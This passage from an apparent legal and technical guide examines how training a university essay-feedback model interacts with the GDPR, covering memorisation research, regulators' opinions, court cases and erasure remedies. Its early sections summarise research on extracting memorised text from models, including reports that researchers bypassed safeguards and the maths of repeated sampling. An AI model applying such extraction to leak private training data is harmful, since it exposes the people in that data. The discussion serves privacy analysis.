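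Safeguards have improved since then, but a later test found large differences between products. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover published books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows the share of the first Harry Potter novel they recovered in long, nearly exact passages.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
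|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model, so the table should not be read as a ranking. Most of the researchers' attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. All four models now have successors, for which these figures may be too high or too low.

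A famous novel is also copied and quoted all over the web, whereas a student essay like Anna's may exist in two places. The experiments show that a model can retain very long passages and that safeguards do not reliably stop it from reproducing them, but they don't measure how often private writing leaks.

*Hubble* comes closer to answering that question with its biographies. When an attacker already knew most facts about a person, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus supplied the missing ones with nearly 100% accuracy after seeing only 16 copies of the biography in training. Accuracy was far lower when the attacker knew only the name. A cousin who knows Anna's family is therefore better placed than a stranger to extract the rest of her story, though most student essays will never have anywhere near 16 copies.

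### Why repeated tries matter

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If one attempt has probability p of producing a passage, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model produces a training passage in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 298. A test with only one attempt can easily miss it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model that always picks its most likely next token. It reproduces 36 tokens of a training passage correctly, gets the 37th wrong and never returns to the original. When tokens are chosen with some randomness, the same model produces the full 50-token passage in 16.2% of attempts.

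An attacker also has to recognise the right answer, because at a 1% success rate per attempt, about 99 of 100 answers are wrong. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can check many sensitive details elsewhere. Anyone can ring a phone number to see who answers, for example. It is harder to check whether a fluent paragraph about a sick brother is real.

Repetition matters even when nobody is attacking the tool. Suppose an ordinary request for feedback on an essay about illness has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing Anna's sentence. If students make 30,000 such requests, there is about a 95% chance that at least one student will see it.

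At the other extreme, some text is in the model but cannot in practice be extracted. Cooper and colleagues calculated how likely Llama 3.1 70B, an openly downloadable model, was to produce each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. To judge which passages it had memorised, they compared the results with those for a newer book by the same author that could not have been in its training data. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least likely memorised passages would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

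### The Hamburg authority's view that models contain no personal data

It is disputed whether the GDPR applies to a language model itself, as well as to the text going in and out. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper published by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) in July 2024, concludes that storing a language model is not processing personal data, so people cannot demand access to the model, or correction or erasure within it. They can still exercise those rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and developers still need a legal basis for training.

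The authority's main argument is that a model does not store the name "Mia Müller". It works with tokens, which are fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and with numbers indicating that "ller" often follows "Mü". Unlike the IP addresses and vehicle numbers in the CJEU's cases, these fragments do not refer to a particular person. The authority also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can turn a model back into its complete training data.

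This argument is right about individual fragments, but it doesn't show that a combination of them contains no personal data. A text file also consists of numbers that mean nothing individually. If a model assigns a 36% probability to an exact sentence about Anna's brother, the information lies in the relationships between the tokens, which training adjusts. A single recoverable sentence about his epilepsy is information about him, even though the full corpus can't be recovered. The paper's reading of the case law is also narrow. It lists exam answers among the identifiers that point to a person, but the CJEU treated those answers as personal data in *Nowak* because of their content, purpose and effect.

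The second argument, which relies on the limits set in *Breyer*, is stronger. HmbBfDI argues that extraction takes expertise, that researchers need the original training data to confirm a match, and that bypassing safeguards may be a crime in Germany. Nasr and colleagues reported spending about $200 on queries, but HmbBfDI replies that this figure leaves out their skills, their time and the nine terabytes of text they used for checking.

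Luo and colleagues found it very hard to extract contact details without strong clues, which supports the authority on this point. But the effort needed to extract text varies too much between models to justify one rule for all of them. Two of the four commercial models continued a novel when simply told to. An attacker who wants one phone number can check it without a corpus, and Anna's classmate would recognise her story. The paper's doubts hold for many people in a large corpus, but not necessarily for all.

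### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The EDPB rejected the general rule five months later, in Opinion 28/2024. It considers that a model can "absorb" personal data in its parameters, even in a form that looks nothing like the original. Some models contain personal data by design, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Authorities must decide case by case whether other models do.

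A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every data subject, taking account of all means reasonably likely to be used:

- that someone extracts the training data about a person directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone obtains such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

The likelihood depends partly on who can access the model, so the EDPB expects more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can use. Authorities should look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, how it trained the model and how well the model withstood attacks. If the documentation does not show that the measures were effective, the authority may find a breach of accountability. The Opinion builds on the 2014 anonymity criteria, which the EDPB is now updating.

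The test follows from the GDPR's definition of personal data, but it is hard for a large developer to satisfy. Nobody can test every prompt for every person in a web-scale corpus, and the EDPB notes that withstanding known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The test is also difficult because the Opinion counts inaccurate personal data that a model infers statistically. If a chatbot wrongly states that Ciara Nolan lives in Cork, the output is about her, but the model may have completed a common pattern without retaining anything about her.

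In July 2024, the Swiss law firm Vischer took a position between those of the two authorities. Its *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) assesses whether a model contains personal data from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and can see the answers. The same model could contain personal data for one company and not for another, which fits the CJEU's later reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*. A company whose staff only use a model to translate manuals is unlikely to ask it about Anna's brother. The weakness is that people may misuse the tool or pass the model on, so the company would have to justify its assumption about their prompts.

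The EDPB's approach is the most convincing starting point because it depends on what people can recover from the model. It is also manageable, since the university can test every essay. The university could train the model on 2,500 essays, keep back 500 similar ones, and calculate how likely the model is to continue passages from each. If the threshold is the highest score among the 500, Cooper and colleagues' method gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 501, or about five of the 2,500 essays. The university would then examine every essay above the threshold. A low score would not prove that an essay is safe, because a different prompt might recover more of it.

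### Memorised song lyrics: *GEMA v OpenAI*

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in favour of GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, in a copyright case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the lyrics in the outputs and those memorised in the model could be infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when they wrote in January 2026.

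The ruling undermines the argument that splitting text into tokens prevents a model from containing it. But the court was applying copyright law, so it had to decide whether a protected work had been copied. It did not have to decide whether a model contains information about an identifiable person, or how much effort an attacker would need to extract that information. Anna's essay may well be protected by copyright too, but a ruling about widely copied lyrics does not establish that a model has memorised her essay.

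### When a model was trained unlawfully

If the university had no legal basis for using the essays, it does not automatically have to switch off the tool. The EDPB sets out three scenarios, which would apply to the university as follows.

| Who runs the model | Does it still contain personal data? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| The university itself | Yes | Assessed case by case; it can make the later use unlawful too |
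| Another college that acquires the model | Yes | The college must show that it checked how the model was trained |
| Either of them, after anonymisation | No | The GDPR does not cover running the model, but does cover new essays that students enter |

In the first scenario, much depends on whether training and use have separate purposes. If the university relies on legitimate interest to run the tool, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test. An order to delete the data would also stop the university from processing that data in the model.

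The EDPB differs most from Hamburg in the second scenario. Under the HmbBfDI paper, only the developer is responsible for unlawful training. Under the Opinion, the other college has to check where the text came from and whether an authority or court has already found an infringement. The riskier its use of the model, the more thorough this check must be. A developer's declaration under the AI Act that its system complies with data protection law is relevant but not conclusive. This division of responsibility is fair because a small college can't audit a trillion-token corpus but can read published decisions.

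One objection to the third scenario is that a developer could break the law, anonymise the model and keep the benefit. The EDPB partly addresses this by leaving authorities free to punish the original training. They can impose a fine, order the deletion of part or all of the dataset or, if proportionate, order the deletion of the model itself. National law may go further, as in Italy, where the data protection code prohibits the use of unlawfully processed data.

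### Italy's decision against OpenAI

The best-known European penalty for a language model, imposed by Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), no longer stands. The case began with a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned the service from processing Italian users' data, then suspended the ban in April in return for changes. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign.

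It found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training its models. It also found that the company had not reported the March data breach to it, had given people inadequate information, had no system for checking users' ages and had not run an earlier information campaign as ordered.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the decision because the Garante lacked the power to make it. Under the GDPR, one lead authority normally handles a company's cross-border processing. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its recognised EU establishment on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened the case but before it decided. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court disagreed. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority, and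 noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The court did not consider OpenAI's other objections. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that, according to the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, the judges never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that the training was lawful, and the Garante's findings on legal basis carry no legal force. The 2023 ban had more practical effect than the fine. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI responded to the ban within weeks by adding a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check.

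### What a person asking for erasure can get

Suppose Anna asks the university to erase her essay after it was used to train the tool. Deleting the stored file would not change the model. If the model still contains her data and she has grounds for erasure, such as unlawful processing, she also has a claim concerning the model under the EDPB's reasoning. The Hamburg data protection authority's reasoning would limit her claim to the model's outputs.

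| Remedy | What it can offer Anna | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training with differential privacy | A limit, set in advance, on what the model could learn from her essay | The small influence that the limit allows |
| Output filter | Quick blocking of known names or sentences | The data in the model, and wordings that the filter misses |
| Machine unlearning | A lower chance that the model produces her text | Uncertainty about prompts that nobody has tested |
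| Retraining without her essay | Removal of the essay's contribution | Copies in other training text, and older copies of the model |

Training with **differential privacy** caps how far any one piece of text can change the model's parameters and adds random noise to each adjustment. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way from the start, on the same mixture of text as its Gemma 2 models. Google gives the privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

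This guarantee strongly protects against word-for-word extraction. Suppose Anna's essay fits into one sequence, and a model trained without it has a one in 100 trillion chance of producing her 20-token sentence. Training on the essay could raise that chance to at most about one in nine billion. The guarantee weakens if her story appears in many sequences, for example through copies of her blog.

The loss of performance is considerable. Google compares VaultGemma with ordinary models from about five years earlier. A university could instead fine-tune an existing model with differential privacy, but *VaultGemma* warns that calling the result "private" would be misleading, because the guarantee would not cover the people in the original training data. The university also cannot add the guarantee after Anna complains. If it had used differential privacy when training on her essay, it could only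 tell her that the model had learned very little from it.

**Output filters.** A filter checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks or changes it if it contains, for example, Anna's full name. The university could install one the same day, but it would have to keep her name on a list, and the filter might also remove other people with that name from the tool's answers. A filter that matches exact sentences would miss reworded facts, and Wei and colleagues found that models could supply personal details learned from paraphrased biographies. Anyone who obtains the model itself can run it without the filter.

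The law-firm blog Privacy World argues that filters should count for little in the legitimate-interest balance, because they only hide the data, which stays in the model. This goes a little too far, since a filter that stops classmates from reading about the illness of a student's brother does reduce the harm to the family. But the criticism is right about erasure, because a filter doesn't delete the data.

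With **machine unlearning**, the university would train the model a little further to make it less likely to reproduce Anna's passages, while also training it on other essays to keep its feedback useful. The university would have to process her essay again to do this before deleting it. Removing only her essay's influence is difficult because no part of the model contains only her essay, and changing too much can damage the tool.

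The EDPB suggests letting people report memorised text together with the prompt that revealed it, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and test whether unlearning has fixed it. This is useful for a known leak, but it helps Anna much less if she does not know which prompt would reveal her essay. A successful test with one prompt is also little evidence that other prompts will not reveal the text.

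Only retraining the model afresh without the essay reliably removes the essay's contribution. The university could return to the model it had before fine-tuning and train it on the other 2,999 essays. It could also collect several requests, retrain once a term, and use a filter until then. For a large model, authorities would weigh the cost and technical difficulty of retraining against the risk to the person and the seriousness of the infringement.

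Even retraining would not remove the story if the original model had already learned it from Anna's blog. The university did not train that model and can't remove the blog from it, so Anna would also have to send her request to its developer.

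## Keeping, sharing and deleting writing samples

Most duties that apply to a stored essay are routine. They begin before the student uploads it and last until the university has deleted every copy.

### One essay from submission to deletion

Suppose Anna has to upload an essay that mentions her brother. By the time she does, the university must have told her why it collects essays and on what legal basis, who will receive them, how long it will keep them, whether they will leave the EU and what rights she has. A short notice on the upload page can do this if it is specific. Anna can't tell from "We may share your work with trusted partners" whether a second marker or a software company will read about her brother.

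The marking system should store Anna's essay under a random code and keep the table that matches codes to names somewhere else. Her lecturer can then open the essays from one seminar, a second marker can read the text without the name, and the system logs who opened each file. The team building the feedback tool should not get access just because it works for the same university. Separate storage limits the damage if either the essays or the table leaks, but it protects Anna less than a student who wrote about an impersonal subject, because details in her essay may still identify her.

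The university also needs a deletion date. The storage limitation principle sets no fixed period, so unless national law does, the university has to derive one from its purpose. If marks become final in March and students can appeal until June, it might delete the essays the following January, which leaves time for late appeals and outside checks on marking standards. It will keep the mark much longer, because Anna may have to prove her degree at age 50. Every copy of an essay needs a deletion date too, as Digi's forgotten test database showed.

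The GDPR allows longer storage solely for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with safeguards. This does not entitle the university to keep all 3,000 essays in case a researcher asks for them one day. The university also cannot meet a deletion deadline by making an anonymous copy and keeping the originals. The EDPB points out that this kind of anonymisation does not contribute to storage limitation.

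### When the university needs an impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment is a written study of the risks that a planned use of data creates for people, and of the measures against those risks. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk, and it names three cases:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
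- large-scale processing of special category data or data on criminal convictions
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

National authorities publish lists of further cases that require an assessment. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party described nine warning signs and advised that processing with two of them usually needs an assessment. The signs include scoring people, using sensitive data, combining datasets, applying new technology, and processing data about people in a weak position relative to the controller.

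The feedback tool shows at least three of these signs, because it applies new technology to essays, some of them sensitive, by students who depend on the university for their degrees. Few people would call marking by hand a high risk, although it would also qualify if the signs were simply counted, since a lecturer scores people who depend on her. The university can record why it did no assessment for hand marking, but it would struggle to give convincing reasons for skipping one for the tool.

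If the assessment shows that the planned measures would still leave a high risk, the university must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to reply and can take six more, so a university that wants its tool ready for September should begin the assessment in the winter.

### Sending the essay to an outside AI provider

A provider that only drafts comments for the university is its processor, and Article 28 sets out what their contract must contain. The provider may act only on documented instructions. It must keep the text secure and confidential, get the university's permission before using subcontractors, help with students' requests, allow audits, and delete or return everything at the end. The GDPR also imposes some duties on processors directly, including security and record-keeping, so an authority can act against the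 provider itself.

The first clause to look for is the one on improving the provider's services. If the provider may train its own models on the essays, it becomes a controller for that use, and both sides need a legal basis for the handover. Whether a large AI company may do this often depends on the type of account. The table gives the terms in OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), as updated in October 2025.

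| OpenAI account | Training on the text | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Depends on the user's settings | Deleted chats go within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team | Not by default | Each user decides; deleted chats go within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | Not by default | The institution decides; deleted chats go within 30 days |
| API (access for the customer's own software) | Not by default | OpenAI's logs go after 30 days |
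| API with zero data retention | Not by default | None |

OpenAI may keep text longer where the law or security requires it. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats and extended storage to five years for those who agreed. The change did not apply to its business and education accounts. The same year, Google warned in its notice for the consumer Gemini app that people review some chats and that it could keep those chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Providers often revise such terms, so the university should keep a copy of the version it signed.

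The most likely breach is that a lecturer pastes Anna's essay into a personal chatbot account to save time. The university then has no processor contract for the text, and a setting in the lecturer's account determines whether the company trains on it. An institutional account solves most of these problems if staff use it.

A university can also ask any provider whether human reviewers will see the essays, and who employs those reviewers. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed US class action in which two ChatGPT users make the unproven allegation that people at outside companies read users' conversations without consent.

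If the text goes to a company outside the EU, or if that company's staff can open it from there, the transfer needs its own justification. For the United States, the simplest justification is the European Commission's 2023 decision that companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework protect data adequately. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, but the CJEU had struck down both of its predecessors, so a careful university also includes the Commission's standard clauses in the contract as a fallback. To rely on those clauses, the university has to assess whether the receiving country's law would undermine them.

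### The ChatGPT logs in *The New York Times v OpenAI*

A court order can override a provider's promise to delete text. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copying millions of its articles to train ChatGPT. The Times and other news organisations wanted users' chats to find out how often ChatGPT repeats their articles. The judges were applying US copyright law and rules of evidence, not deciding what the GDPR permits.

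On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all chat output "that would otherwise be deleted". The order included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI had promised to remove within 30 days. It covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and ordinary API customers, but not Enterprise, Edu or zero-retention customers. It would therefore have covered Anna's essay in her lecturer's personal account, but not in a university's Edu account.

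OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. The order also ended the duty to preserve stored chats from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Accounts linked to a list of website domains remained under the preservation duty wherever their users were.

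The parties also fought over which chats the news organisations could see. The news organisations had proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million and finally accepted 20 million. OpenAI removed identifying details from these chats, but then wanted to search them for news content and hand over only the matches. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

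In its objection to that order, OpenAI (2025) relied on the news organisations' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million chats, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. The rest could include letters to a partner or questions about someone's immigration status. OpenAI also argued that removing identifiers cannot guarantee anonymity, and cited the Times's own reporting on the AOL search logs. It pointed to a 2021 case in the same court in which the judge let the weight-loss company Noom search its chat logs first and hand over only the relevant ones.

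District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), Wang had found that even chats without news text matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they can show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with journalism. Fair use is the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. Stein accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but considered them adequately protected by the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on how the parties may use evidence. He added that users, unlike people whose phones the authorities tap, had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

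OpenAI was right about identification, but the news organisations had the better argument on relevance. A keyword search can find copied sentences, but it cannot show whether a chat about yesterday's election replaced a visit to a newspaper's site. This is a reason to analyse a broad sample of chats, though not necessarily to hand over the full text of each one.

In a request for sanctions, the news organisations say that an AI tool made over 19 billion redactions in the chats OpenAI produced in December 2025 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Wang put this at more than a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a fuller version on 22 January 2026. The news organisations also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, and that since 2023 it had held another 78 million chats with identifying details already removed. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to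 produce 88 million further logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

OpenAI replied in August that the request for sanctions mischaracterises events and attacks routine practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The fair use ruling in the copyright dispute was still pending on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

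### What a GDPR controller would have to ask

A controller bound by the GDPR could not justify keeping or handing over the chats just by citing a US court order. Under Article 6, a legal obligation counts as a legal basis only if it comes from EU or national law, so the controller would probably need to rely on its legitimate interest in defending itself, which requires a balancing test. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer data is enforceable only under an international agreement, unless the GDPR provides another ground for the transfer, for example that it is necessary for legal claims.

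The controller would then have to ask whether it needs everyone's chats. The right to erasure does not apply where the data is necessary for legal claims, but that would be hard to show for all the chats when at most six in 100,000 are likely to be relevant. The News Plaintiffs' filing quotes Stein's remark that OpenAI had cited no case requiring the least burdensome form of disclosure. An EU court would start closer to OpenAI's position. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), which concerned a Swedish building firm's staff register, the CJEU held that a court ordering the production of such evidence must weigh the interests of the people in it and consider less intrusive means, such as pseudonymising the data.

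Finally, the controller would have to ask whether the chats are still personal data for the recipients. Among 20 million pieces of free text, some are almost certainly personal data.

The university should choose an account that stores as little as possible, ideally nothing, because a court cannot order a provider to produce an essay that it never kept.

### When a text about several people is requested

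Anna can ask the university for a copy of her data, and it normally has one month to answer. Under Article 15(4), the copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, but this rarely justifies withholding her own essay. She wrote the passage about her brother, so she learns nothing new about him by getting it back. Under *Nowak*, she can also have the lecturer's comments.

Her brother's request is harder. The university could give him the sentences about his seizures and leave out the paragraph in which Anna describes her own depression. If it can't separate the two without exposing her, it could summarise what it holds about him. The GDPR's recitals state that concern for others should not lead a controller to withhold all information.

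Suppose instead that Ben reviewed Anna's essay anonymously for a class exercise. The review is about her work, so she has a strong claim to see it, but in a seminar of 12 she may recognise his style even without his name. The university has to weigh how much she would lose by getting only a summary against how much Ben would lose if she recognised him. It can probably release a mild review in full, but a summary of each criticism might be fairer if the review is harsh. A promise of anonymity made to Ben beforehand would count in his favour.

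### Withdrawn consent and the copies that remain

Erasure is easier for the university if it has relied on consent for as little as possible. Suppose Ben agreed to put his essay in a research collection and later changes his mind. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so if he agreed with one click, the university cannot require a signed letter to withdraw. Research done before he withdraws stays lawful. After that, the university must stop using the essay on the basis of his consent. It must also erase the essay from the collection unless he has agreed to something else that covers it or another legal ground applies.

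The right to erasure has an exception for research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. Erasing one essay out of 3,000 will seldom do that, though erasing one from a study of the only six essays in a rare dialect might. The EDPB's draft research guidelines accept broad consent, with safeguards, where researchers do not yet know their exact purposes, and Digital Watch notes that controllers can combine it with separate requests for each project. Separate requests give Ben a chance to withdraw before a project relies on his text.

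Deleting the main file is the easy part. The other places need different treatment:

- **Backups.** The GDPR makes no exception for them, but removing one essay from a compressed archive may mean rewriting the archive. A defensible practice is to let old backups expire on a short, fixed schedule, use them only for recovery, and keep a list of deleted codes so that a restored backup doesn't bring Ben's essay back.
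- **Annotations.** A researcher may have labelled a sentence "angry" and pasted it into a spreadsheet. The label and the quotation are both about Ben while anyone can connect them to him. A total such as "412 angry sentences" can usually stay.
- **Embeddings.** The university has to remove the essay's list of numbers from any search index. Some indexes only hide a deleted entry until someone rebuilds them, so it should schedule the rebuild.
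- **Shared copies.** The university must tell every recipient about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and must tell Ben who they are if he asks. If it published the essay, it has to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers who are processing it.

Writing samples can be managed only if someone has recorded where each copy went. The 78 million chats in the OpenAI case illustrate the difficulty, because deleting a chat from an account does not by itself remove it from a separate research dataset. Erasing what a model has learned from a sample is even harder.

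### Children's writing

The university may also hold essays by children, for instance from a summer school for 15-year-olds. Where an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, Article 8 requires a parent's authorisation if the child is under 16, an age that member states may lower to 13. This requirement does not apply when a school collects homework under another legal basis. The child still has the same rights as an adult, and the notice must be in language that a child can understand.

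Children's writing needs more careful screening than students' writing. A nine-year-old asked to describe the weekend may write that Dad slept in the car again, without realising that this is private. Under the GDPR's recitals, the right to erasure is particularly relevant to people who consented as children without being fully aware of the risks, and these people can still use it as adults. Anyone who holds a collection of children's writing should therefore be able to find each author's text for as long as it remains personal data.

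Parents usually exercise a young child's rights, but their interests can conflict with the child's. If a father requests his child's essay on the child's behalf, the school should consider whether he is acting for the child or for himself. The answer will depend largely on national law on parental responsibility and the child's maturity. Adult volunteers are a better source of writing samples for training a model, unless the tool is meant for children.

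### Three ways to give researchers access

| | Open publication | Access under agreement | Secure environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the essays | Anyone | Approved researchers, on their own machines | Approved researchers, on the university's system |
| Removing an essay later | Only from the university's site | Depends on each recipient | Immediate, apart from backups |
| Detecting misuse | Almost impossible | Difficult | Possible from the logs |
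| Main cost to research | Heavy screening before release | Vetting and paperwork | Fewer tools and checked exports |

Open publication has scientific value, because anyone can check the results and a researcher without a well-known employer gets the same data as everyone else. But the university cannot recall a published essay if its writer later becomes identifiable.

An agreement keeps the number of readers small and lets the university sue a recipient who breaks it. It suits text that would do little harm if exposed. The OpenAI case used a stricter version. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, tight access controls were meant to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that were not directly relevant.

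The same lawsuit shows how frustrating a secure environment can be. The news organisations had to inspect OpenAI's training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that engineers had erased their programs and search results. OpenAI answered that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, but that no data was lost. Opponents in court have little reason to help each other, so a university library should do better, but it would still need to budget for software, support staff and quick checks of results.

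The secure environment is the best default for the full 3,000 essays. The university could also share a carefully screened set of conventional essays under agreement, and publish tables of results whose counts are too large to identify anyone. If it wants to publish full essays openly, it should ask for new ones from adults who know that anyone will be able to read them, and tell them not to write about their families.
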